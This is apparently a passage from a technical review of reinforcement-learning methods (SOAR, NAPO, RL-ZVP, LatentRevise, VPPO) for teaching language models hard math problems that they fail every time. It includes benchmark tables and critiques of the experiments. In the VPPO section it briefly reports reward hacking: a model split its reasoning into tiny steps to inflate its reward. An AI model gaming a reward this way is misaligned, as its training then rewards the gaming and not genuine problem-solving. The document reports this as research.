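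At a success rate of 0.3%, a student that answers 64 problems once each has about a 17% chance of getting at least one right. These chance successes let a small improvement show up in the teacher's reward, but they also let a poor practice set receive a reward by luck. Averaging over many answers limits the effect of luck. Three rounds with sixteen students each produce a total of 3,072 answers to hard problems, and a promotion requires about 31 more correct answers than the unpractised student would give.

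### Results on three hard sets

Sundaram and colleagues took their problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and HARP, a collection of competition problems. The 128-failure filter left 719 problems from MATH, 316 from OlympiadBench and 1,428 from HARP. They used half of each set for testing. Each attempt was limited to 1,024 tokens, so some failures may have been unfinished solutions.

Each cell in the table shows pass@1 and then pass@32 on the test half.

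| Training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.3% / 7.5% | 0.2% / 6.4% | 0.2% / 5.8% |
| Hard problems | 0.5% / 9.6% | 0.4% / 8.2% | 0.3% / 6.9% |
| Hard + problems from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 1.0% / 14.1% | 0.4% / 9.6% | 0.4% / 9.1% |
| Hard + SOAR's stored problems | 1.7% / 18.9% | 0.7% / 12.3% | 0.5% / 12.0% |
| Hard + 128 ordinary MATH problems | 2.1% / 21.8% | 0.6% / 11.9% | 1.0% / 14.6% |
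| Hard + 6,750 ordinary MATH problems | 2.7% / 22.0% | 1.7% / 16.2% | 0.9% / 13.1% |

For OlympiadBench, the SOAR problems came from runs that rewarded progress on HARP, so the gain there shows some transfer between collections.

The students still failed nearly every attempt. If every MATH problem had a success rate of 1.7%, pass@32 would be 42%. The measured pass@32 was only 18.9%, so a minority of problems accounted for most of the successes.

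On MATH, students trained on practice problems for 64 steps and then only on hard problems. Their scores kept rising after the switch, which suggests that practice made the hard problems easier to learn from. On the other two collections, scores jumped soon after the same switch and then crashed, so Sundaram and colleagues mixed practice and hard problems throughout training.

Adding 128 randomly chosen MATH problems worked better than SOAR on two of the three collections and about as well on HARP. Where suitable easier problems already exist, using them is simpler and takes far less compute. However, SOAR scored 12.3% on the HARP test, compared with 8.7% for adding 128 ordinary HARP problems.

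The trained teacher solved no more of the hard MATH problems than the starting model did, so learning to write useful practice problems did not make it better at solving the hard ones. All the published figures are for one three-billion-parameter model. Sundaram's slide deck, *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, mentions a similar trend with an eight-billion-parameter model but gives no numbers.

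### What the search costs

A SOAR run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 H100 or H200 GPUs, which is roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. Training one student on the finished problems took about 96 GPU-hours.

Sundaram and colleagues tested whether extra compute alone would help by training directly on the hard MATH problems with 128 attempts per problem instead of 32. Pass@32 rose from 9.6% to 12.4%, well short of SOAR's result. However, this control only quadrupled the sampling of a single student run, while a SOAR run uses 16 to 20 times as much compute as a student run.

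Over 200 rounds, the students in a SOAR run make about 8 million attempts at practice problems. The same number of attempts, divided evenly among the 359 hard MATH training problems, would give each problem about 23,000. A problem with a success rate of 0.01% would then yield about two successes, which a method such as PrefixRL could reuse. The SOAR paper doesn't compare its method with searching the hard problems directly in this way.

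### Rewarding progress or difficulty

Many earlier systems that write their own problems use a reward that takes less compute, based on how difficult a problem is for the student. For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained three teachers with a learnability reward, which is 1 minus the student's success rate, or 0 if the student never succeeds. Faro and colleagues use the same score to choose puzzle levels, but here a success means matching the teacher's own answer. This reward doesn't require inner training runs or hard problems.

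But a low success rate doesn't show that a problem is worth practising. If the teacher's answer is wrong and the student gives the same answer once in 32 attempts, the problem earns 0.97. A sound exercise that the student solves 24 times out of 32 earns only 0.25.

Students trained on problems from one of the three teachers made little or no progress on any of the collections. Students of the other two did better, but three teachers are too few to estimate how often this failure occurs. Learning curves varied much less among students whose teachers were rewarded for progress.

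The teachers rewarded for difficulty also wrote problems that were much less varied. The table shows variety as a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of problem a set contains. A set of 128 identical problems would score 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each problem was well-posed, meaning complete and solvable, and whether its answer was correct.

| Source of the problems | Vendi score | Well-posed | Correct answer |
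|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.9 | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Teachers rewarded for difficulty | 10.8 | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| Teachers rewarded for progress | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| SOAR's stored problems | 28.3 | 64.6% | 32.8% |

The learnability reward does not penalize a teacher for repeating a type of problem that scores well. Under SOAR, repetition probably earns less reward, because a student learns little from 64 near-copies and a promoted student has already learned from earlier problems of that type.

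Other work on self-written problems describes the same danger. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies a "diversity illusion" as a key cause of collapse. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) explains this illusion as new wording that hides repeated content. According to the review *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), models without outside correction tend to write clean, familiar tasks and neglect rare, demanding ones.

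### Showing the teacher the hard problem

A difficulty reward can work better if the teacher sees the hard problem that the practice should help solve. In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-Coder-7B a hard programming problem and had it write an easier version, called a lemma. The model then wrote a harder version of the lemma, called a lift, without seeing the original problem. The reward is highest for lemmas solved in 50% of attempts and lifts solved in 10%.

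In one hard problem, the model must find how far a man in iron armour can move on a grid where magnets stop him. In the lemma, it must find the largest connected open area in a maze, and the lift adds diagonal connections to that maze. Both let the model practise the kind of search the hard problem requires, without the magnets.

Across three training runs, GASP solved 11 of Jana and colleagues' 146 hard problems, meaning that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded at some point in training. Many of these problems were no longer solved at the next check. The comparison methods solved none, but the 146 problems were the ones these methods had already failed to solve, so the comparison favours GASP. Fresh samples from the other methods might have solved a few, as fresh samples from Llama did in the SOAR experiments.

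GASP also rejects problems that closely resemble earlier ones, because the variety of problems collapsed in some runs without this filter. Jana and colleagues argue that SOAR's reward can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard, and that the need to train the student repeatedly is a practical limitation.

### Wrong answers in the practice problems

Only about a third of SOAR's stored problems had a correct answer. Teachers rewarded for difficulty gave correct answers more than half the time, yet their problems helped students less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a problem's structure and coherence matter more than the correctness of its answer.

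One sound example is to find the area of a one-metre path around a garden of 15 by 8 metres, with the answer 50. In a flawed example, the answer given for "the value of x" in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1) is 2, although nothing in the problem determines x.

Wrong stored answers may do little harm because of how reinforcement learning uses them. If none of the student's 32 attempts reaches the wrong answer, the student learns almost nothing from them beyond layout. The damage comes when the student makes the same mistake and training reinforces it. Supervised fine-tuning reinforces every wrong solution, which may be why such solutions hurt Llama in the mid-training experiments.

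Variety among the correct problems could therefore be enough to explain why SOAR's problems worked better, even if the wrong answers contributed nothing. About a third of SOAR's 128 to 256 problems were correct, which gives 42 to 84 correct problems of many kinds. A set of 128 from the teachers rewarded for difficulty would contain about 71 correct problems, but of far fewer kinds.

A direct test would train students on the same problems after correcting or removing the wrong answers, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. Training with SOAR reduced the share of ambiguous problems from 42.4% to 21.3%, which gives some support to the importance of coherence. But it also raised the share of correct answers, so this result doesn't separate the two explanations either.

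### Knowledge already in the model

SOAR uses little outside information. Correct answers to the hard problems affect the teacher only through the students' scores, and the practice problems come entirely from what the model learned earlier. Problems from an untrained teacher sometimes helped students as much as those from a trained one, but less reliably. Sundaram and colleagues infer that the starting model can already write useful problems and that the outer loop makes it do so more consistently.

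This suggests that some hard problems need knowledge the model has but fails to apply. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, found similar results with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They gave it 98 problems that it had failed on every previous attempt, this time adding one simpler problem with a worked solution to each prompt. Average accuracy on the hard problems rose from 0% to 46.9%. Stronger models had chosen and solved the simpler problems, so the examples also pointed to the right method.

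*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) looked for new steps in solutions written after reinforcement learning. In a random sample, a human reader confirmed ten steps that were missing from the starting model's failed solutions. Nine of them appeared in other solutions from the starting model. Ten steps are too few for a precise estimate, but the result fits the view that training often helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

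A capable model doesn't always write useful practice problems. Lu and colleagues asked a strong model for variations on hard problems, and training on these gave an average score of 63.9% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 65.3% for training on the originals. The variations often changed only surface details. Training on problems made by splitting each original into simpler parts, writing new versions of the parts and recombining them gave 69.2%.

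### Removing the outside answers

SOAR still needs correct answers to the hard training problems. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) studies training without any correct answers. Its models received problems instead of writing their own. They wrote several solutions to each problem and judged those solutions themselves. Training then made the solutions they accepted more likely relative to those they rejected.

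The main test used Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Puzzles with more people are harder. Google's Gemma 3 4B trained on puzzles with two or three people and, in some runs, then moved on to puzzles with four or five. The test included puzzles with up to eight.

| Training | All test puzzles | 6–8 people |
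|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Self-judged, one round | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Self-judged, three rounds | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| Self-judged, 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Correct labels, one round | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| Correct labels, 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 53.3% | 28.2% |

Self-judged training doubled accuracy on puzzles larger than any in the training set, so the gains carried over to harder cases. But the share of all puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose only from 78.0% to 78.8% after three rounds. The model became more likely to give solutions it could already find, and the puzzles it couldn't solve in 32 attempts mostly stayed unsolved.

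The model's ability to judge solutions was one bottleneck. In a sample of 100 solutions, the untrained 4B model accepted 26 of 50 correct ones and 21 of 50 wrong ones. The 12B model did better when it could criticise and revise its solutions, reaching 52.8%, nearly the 53.6% that correct labels gave. The gains on ordinary mathematics were small. The 4B model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and slipped from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K.

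In the SOAR experiments, by contrast, pass@32 on MATH was roughly double what training on hard problems alone achieved. One likely reason is that SOAR used correct answers twice, first to reward the teacher and again to train new students on the hard problems. The second use may matter a great deal, because even students given problems from teachers rewarded for difficulty reached 14.1% pass@32 on MATH, and they too trained on the hard problems. The tests also differ in difficulty and training method, so they don't measure how much each use contributed.

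## Learning from groups in which every attempt fails

Hints, old successes and practice problems all use material from outside the failed group. The group itself also contains thousands of tokens of the model's own reasoning. Some attempts may come closer to a solution than others, but the correctness reward gives them all an advantage of zero. If a program could identify the more promising failures, training could treat them differently without waiting for a success.

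Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for such a difference in the model's uncertainty as it writes. Their method, Negative-Augmented Policy Optimization (NAPO), ranks failures by this uncertainty and penalises some more than others. With 256 attempts per problem, a model trained this way solved 80.0% of AIME 2024, compared with 70.0% for GRPO, a gain of three problems. It is less clear that the ranking produced this gain.

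### The moment of first success

A problem's time to first success is the first training step that produces a correct attempt at it. To study it, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on the same 1,024 DAPO problems, with eight attempts per problem at each step. Because the problems stayed the same, the researchers could compare failures that came shortly before a success with failures on problems that remained unsolved.

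The two kinds of failure differed mainly near the beginning of the response, where the model's next-token entropy was higher on problems it would soon solve. The difference disappeared later in the response.

To express this as a single number, they calculate the entropy H at each token, using only the 20 most probable choices, and then take e^H. This is roughly the number of options the model is choosing between. It equals 2, for example, when two tokens are equally likely. The ratio is

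d = (average e^H over the first 20% of tokens) / (average e^H over the whole response)

A ratio above 1 means that the model was more uncertain in the opening than in the response as a whole.

### From a ranking to unequal penalties

If any attempt in a group succeeds, NAPO uses the ordinary GRPO advantages. If all of them fail, attempt i gets

A_i = −(d_i − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

where d_min and d_max are the lowest and highest ratios in the group. The table works through a group of four failures with invented values.

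| Attempt | Options, first 20% | Options, remaining 80% | Options, whole response | Ratio d | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.67 | −1 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.95 | 1.8 | 0.67 | 0 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | −0.33 |

Attempt A most resembles the failures that precede a success, yet it gets the largest penalty. Zhu and colleagues reason that a small update can change the model's choice where the model is uncertain. They measure this flexibility by 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each possible next token. The result is 0.02 when two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, and 0.5 when each has 50%. They argue that penalising a confident failure wastes effort because the text will hardly change.

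The argument doesn't fully support the method. It is a reason to penalise attempts with high total uncertainty, but the ratio removes the overall level of uncertainty. Attempt D, the most uncertain of the four, gets only a third of A's penalty. The derivation also concerns which penalties most reduce the probability of the failed attempts, and doesn't show whether that probability moves to a correct solution.

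Zhu and colleagues labelled each failure by whether the model later solved the problem, so all eight failures on a problem at a given step have the same label. The finding may therefore identify problems close to a first success, but it doesn't show which of the eight failures to penalise. Rescaling within each group also discards the comparison between problems, because a group with ratios from 1.5 to 1.7 and another with ratios from 0.5 to 0.7 both get penalties from 0 to 1.

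### Two replays from the same checkpoint

First successes were most common near the start of the ten steps. Zhu and colleagues restarted training from that point twice, with the same model, data order and settings, so the two replays differed only in the random sampling of attempts. They then counted how many problems went from no successes in 64 attempts to at least one, and how many went the other way. The table gives averages over three runs.

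| | Replay 1 | Replay 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems newly solved | 120 | 117.7 |
| Training problems no longer solved | 116 | 102.7 |
| Average time to first success, in steps | 1.213 | 1.225 |
| AIME 2025, newly solved (of 20) | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| MATH-Beyond, newly solved (of 134) | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| Average ratio d before a first success | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Replay 1 had higher ratios and slightly more first successes, the pattern Zhu and colleagues expected. But on the training problems, the difference was only about two in 120, and replay 1 also lost more problems. Its net gain was 4 problems, compared with 15 for replay 2. The results on new problems favour replay 1 more clearly, but two replays are too few to establish a relationship.

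Many of these changes may not reflect learning. A problem with a constant success rate of 1% yields no success in 64 attempts about 53% of the time. If two such samples were compared, the problem would appear newly solved in a quarter of cases and lost in another quarter. Chance alone would therefore produce nearly equal numbers of newly solved and lost problems, as in replay 1. Early uncertainty may be a sign that a problem's success rate is already above zero, perhaps because varied openings give the model more ways to reach the answer. The ratio would then be useful for prediction even if early uncertainty does not cause the first success.

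Even as a predictor, the ratio was weak when Zhu and colleagues measured its accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 512 programming problems and compared 83 cases in which a problem was about to be solved with 550 in which it was not. When they used a similar ratio to compare one case of each kind, it correctly identified the problem about to be solved about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This version used plain entropy over the first half of the response, a window they chose from three after comparing them on the same data.

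### Results on competition problems

Zhu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO collection with NAPO and with GRPO. Each cell in the table shows pass@1, then pass@256. The MATH-Beyond benchmark is designed to test whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what its base model can do.

| Test | Starting model | GRPO | NAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 8.6% / 73.3% | 28.3% / 70.0% | 29.9% / 80.0% |
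| AIME 2025 | 3.1% / 40.0% | 13.5% / 46.7% | 12.2% / 53.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 28.5% / 100% | 73.5% / 97.5% | 71.4% / 97.5% |
| MATH-Beyond | 4.3% / 39.8% | 13.4% / 33.7% | 13.5% / 35.9% |

The gains in pass@256 are 10.0 points on AIME 2024 (three problems) and 6.6 points on AIME 2025 (two problems). Pass@1 hardly changed. On MATH-Beyond, NAPO did better than GRPO at pass@256 but still solved fewer problems than the starting model.

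NAPO also solved more of the test problems than GRPO within the first 50 training steps, though GRPO later caught up. The method adds only about 0.03% to the time per step because it uses probabilities that the training system has already computed.

After 100 steps of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NAPO had a higher pass@256 than GRPO on AIME 2024 (37.8% versus 33.3%) but a lower one on AIME 2025 (13.3% versus 20.0%). Zhu and colleagues had kept the 20% window they chose for Qwen, and they suggest that other models may need different settings.

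### Whether the ranking causes the gains

To test the ranking, Zhu and colleagues gave every attempt in a failed group the same advantage of −0.1. At pass@1, the resulting model scored 20 points lower than NAPO on AIME 2024 and 10 points lower on AIME 2025. This puts it close to the starting model on both tests, so the constant penalty cancelled most of the improvement that training on the other groups would normally produce. With a constant advantage of −1, pass@256 on AIME 2024 was 30 points below NAPO's, which puts it well below the starting model's.

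These controls are good evidence that equal penalties are harmful, but they don't show that early uncertainty is the right basis for unequal ones. NAPO also varies the size of the penalties and always leaves at least one failure unpenalised, and either feature might be protecting the model instead. A better control would keep the same penalties but assign them to the failures at random. If that worked equally well, the ranking would be irrelevant. Reversing the ranking would be another useful test.

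Each comparison also uses only one training run per method. Zhu and colleagues repeated the evaluation of the −0.1 control four times, but they note that this doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. That variation matters because the lead on AIME is only two or three problems.

### Where the probability goes

The main objection to learning from failures alone is that ruling out one wrong answer doesn't identify the right one. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) showed that penalizing a sampled token lowers its score and raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own current probability.

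Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 70%, B 29.9% and C 0.1%, and training adjusts the scores directly with a step size of 1. The table shows the probabilities after a penalty of −1.

| Penalised token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.100% |
| A | 56.2% | 43.7% | 0.108% |
| B | 90.4% | 9.5% | 0.064% |

If A is wrong and B is right, penalising A helps a lot. If only C is right, penalising A barely helps, and penalising B makes things worse because most of B's lost probability moves to A, the model's most likely wrong answer.

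Redistributing probability is therefore most useful when the model keeps making the same wrong choice and a right choice is the next most likely. The model must already be able to produce most of the solution. If the solution needs a step that the model almost never writes, penalties mostly move probability from one wrong approach to another.

The favourable condition held in the experiments of Zhu, Xia and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset using only its wrong attempts. Pass@1 on the test problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, almost as high as GRPO's 76.3%. Pass@256 stayed at 96.9%, while GRPO lowered it to 95.5%. Because the starting model could already solve nearly every test problem within 256 attempts, there was usually a correct solution to receive the probability taken from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the penalties refine existing knowledge and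 don't introduce new behaviour.

They also proposed a version that keeps the successes but gives them less weight. Zhu, Liu and colleagues tried it on the harder DAPO collection, with successes at half weight. Pass@256 on AIME 2024 fell from the starting model's 73.3% to 56.7%.

A penalty can also damage correct reasoning in a failed attempt. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied a single GRPO update to individual problems and measured how the probability of the correct attempts changed. For some problems, that probability rose very little or fell. Removing the penalties on wrong attempts often made the increase several times larger. In the worst cases, the wrong attempts were nearly correct or had the right answer in the wrong format, so the penalties also applied to steps they shared with the correct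 attempts.

Penalties were still useful overall, since removing all of them lowered average performance by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues studied only groups with both successes and failures. The danger is probably greater when every attempt fails, because the group has no success to raise the probability of the shared steps again.

### Sparing the uncertain tokens

RL-ZVP, which Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) introduced in *No Prompt Left Behind*, also uses entropy but applies it to individual tokens. In a group of failures, the token at position t gets the advantage

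A_t = −α(H_max − H_t)

where H_max is the highest entropy in that attempt and α is usually 0.1. If H_max is 2, a token with entropy 2 gets no penalty, one with entropy 1 gets −0.1 and one with entropy 0 gets −0.2. The aim is to preserve words at which the model chooses between lines of reasoning, so that it can try those lines again.

RL-ZVP gives its largest penalties to the tokens the model is most confident in. This is nearly the opposite of the reasoning behind NAPO, which favours penalties where the model is uncertain, though NAPO compares whole attempts and RL-ZVP compares tokens within an attempt. Because an update barely changes the probabilities of the most confident tokens, RL-ZVP may be gentler than a constant penalty.

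Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL-ZVP on the DAPO collection and reported an average accuracy 5.2 points higher than GRPO's on six mathematics benchmarks. But RL-ZVP also learns from groups in which every attempt succeeds, and these seem to account for much of the gain. The table shows a smaller model's accuracy, averaged over three benchmarks, when it was trained without parts of the method.

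| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.8% |
| RL-ZVP, all-wrong groups only | 47.3% |
| RL-ZVP, all-right groups only | 47.8% |
| RL-ZVP, both, without entropy | 46.9% |
| RL-ZVP, both | 49.9% |

Learning from failed groups alone added about half a point. The method is also sensitive to α, and lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 removed the whole gain.

In a less favourable outside comparison, *Distill Where You Fail*, Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that RL-ZVP scored 0.2 to 2.4 points lower than GRPO in mathematics on all three models they trained. In programming, RL-ZVP did better than GRPO on two of the models and slightly worse on the third.

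### Revising a failed attempt

Unlike NAPO and RL-ZVP, which never give the model the correct answer, LatentRevise (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct final answer to turn a failed attempt into a successful one. It doesn't need a worked solution or a stronger model.

The method keeps the first 80% of a failed attempt and represents each token by its embedding, the list of numbers that the model receives as input. It adjusts these numbers in ten small steps without changing the model's parameters. The adjustments make the correct answer more probable after the phrase "the final answer is", make the original ending less probable and keep the text fluent. The model then writes a new ending from the adjusted opening. If the ending reaches the correct answer, the method converts the opening back into ordinary tokens and adds the whole attempt to the group, so that GRPO can compare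 a success with the failures.

Unrestricted adjustments could encode the answer in embeddings that correspond to no real text, so each step moves an embedding only part of the way towards a real token's embedding. With the published step sizes, the original token keeps about two thirds of its weight after ten steps, so converting the opening back to text probably restores much of the original wording. The new endings often include phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider", which suggests that many recovered attempts begin with the original mistake and then correct it.

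The new ending still comes from the adjusted numbers, which may contain information missing from the restored words. Some endings may therefore reach the right answer without a good reason, and the checker would accept them.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on DAPO problems that a model had failed 32 times. It produced at least one success on about 40% of them, though more ordinary sampling would probably have done the same for some of these problems. The table shows pass@1 and pass@32, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, after training only on the failed problems.

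| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.1% / 46.7% | 18.2% / 64.4% |
| GRPO, 8 attempts | 14.7% / 44.8% | 19.4% / 62.8% |
| GRPO, 16 attempts | 17.7% / 50.7% | 21.0% / 58.9% |
| GRPO with LatentRevise, 8 attempts | 18.1% / 53.5% | 22.6% / 65.1% |

LatentRevise did better than doubling the number of attempts and took less time (7.2 hours rather than 9.6 for the smaller model). However, the larger model's pass@32 rose by less than a point overall.

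For the smaller model, the term that favours the correct answer contributed much more than the term that discourages the original ending. Average pass@1 fell to 11.0%, below the starting model, when the first term was removed, and to 17.3%, less than a point below the full method, when only the second was removed.

Giving the teacher the correct answer isn't enough by itself. When Guo and colleagues tried this in on-policy self-distillation, the smaller model's pass@1 fell to 7.1%.

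### Rewarding the correct opening steps

A wrong final answer often follows several correct steps. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed attempts and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps.

They also gave such openings back to the model. On 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the model failed all 32 attempts from the start but succeeded at least once from one of its own correct openings. This doesn't prove that the openings made success more likely, because the model also had more attempts, with 32 from each opening and up to 1,024 per problem. At a success rate of 0.3%, 1,024 attempts from the start would include at least one success about 95% of the time.

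The training method Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO) includes a process reward model, a separate network that scores each step of a solution. VPPO uses the scores only to find the first step that scores below 0.8. In a failed attempt, it assigns a value of 0.5 to each token before that step and 0 to the rest. It then averages these values over each attempt and subtracts the group's mean.

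Suppose that four attempts fail and the rewarded openings make up 40%, 20%, 20% and 0% of their tokens. If each token in a rewarded opening earns 0.5 and every other token earns 0, the attempts' average rewards per token are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.1. Subtracting this mean gives every token in a rewarded opening an advantage of +0.4 and every other token −0.1. Training therefore encourages the good start of an attempt and discourages what follows.

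Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of reward can reduce the number of attempts needed from exponential in the number of steps to roughly linear, much as a combination lock takes far fewer tries to open if each dial clicks at the right number. The theorem covers a simplified tree of reasoning steps. In practice, the step checker makes mistakes, and a correct step, such as restating the problem, doesn't always make progress.

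The model also learned to exploit the reward by splitting its reasoning into many tiny steps, so that more text came before the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by not rewarding the last part of each correct opening.

VPPO raised average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% with GRPO to 35.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 36.6% to 38.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base. On AIME, pass@128 rose by 3.5 and 6.6 points, respectively. Each training step took about 1.1 times as long. Both models trained on ordinary MATH problems, and Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for problems that the model had always failed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from all-failed groups.

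### What each method needs

All four methods produce an update when every attempt fails, but they draw on different information.

| Method | What distinguishes the failures | Information beyond right-or-wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| NAPO | Uncertainty in the opening | None |
| RL-ZVP | Uncertainty at each token | None |
| LatentRevise | Changes that make the correct answer more likely | The correct final answer, used directly |
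| VPPO | Position of the first error | A model trained to judge steps |

NAPO and RL-ZVP are the easiest to add to an existing system, but the objection about wrong answers applies most directly to them. If the stored answer were replaced with a different one that no attempt had reached, their updates on a failed group would not change, just as with the correctness reward. VPPO would not use the new answer either, but its step checker brings in mathematical knowledge from another source. LatentRevise would produce a different update.

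Han and colleagues measured how much it helps to train on a stronger model's correct solutions when every attempt in a group fails. They first had the stronger model guide Qwen3-1.7B only by scoring the tokens of its failed attempts. Most of this guidance was negative, and average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 51.4%, compared with 51.6% for GRPO alone. The average rose to 53.2% when they gave more weight to problems the stronger model could solve and concentrated on the most informative tokens, and to 55.4% when they also trained on the stronger model's correct solutions.
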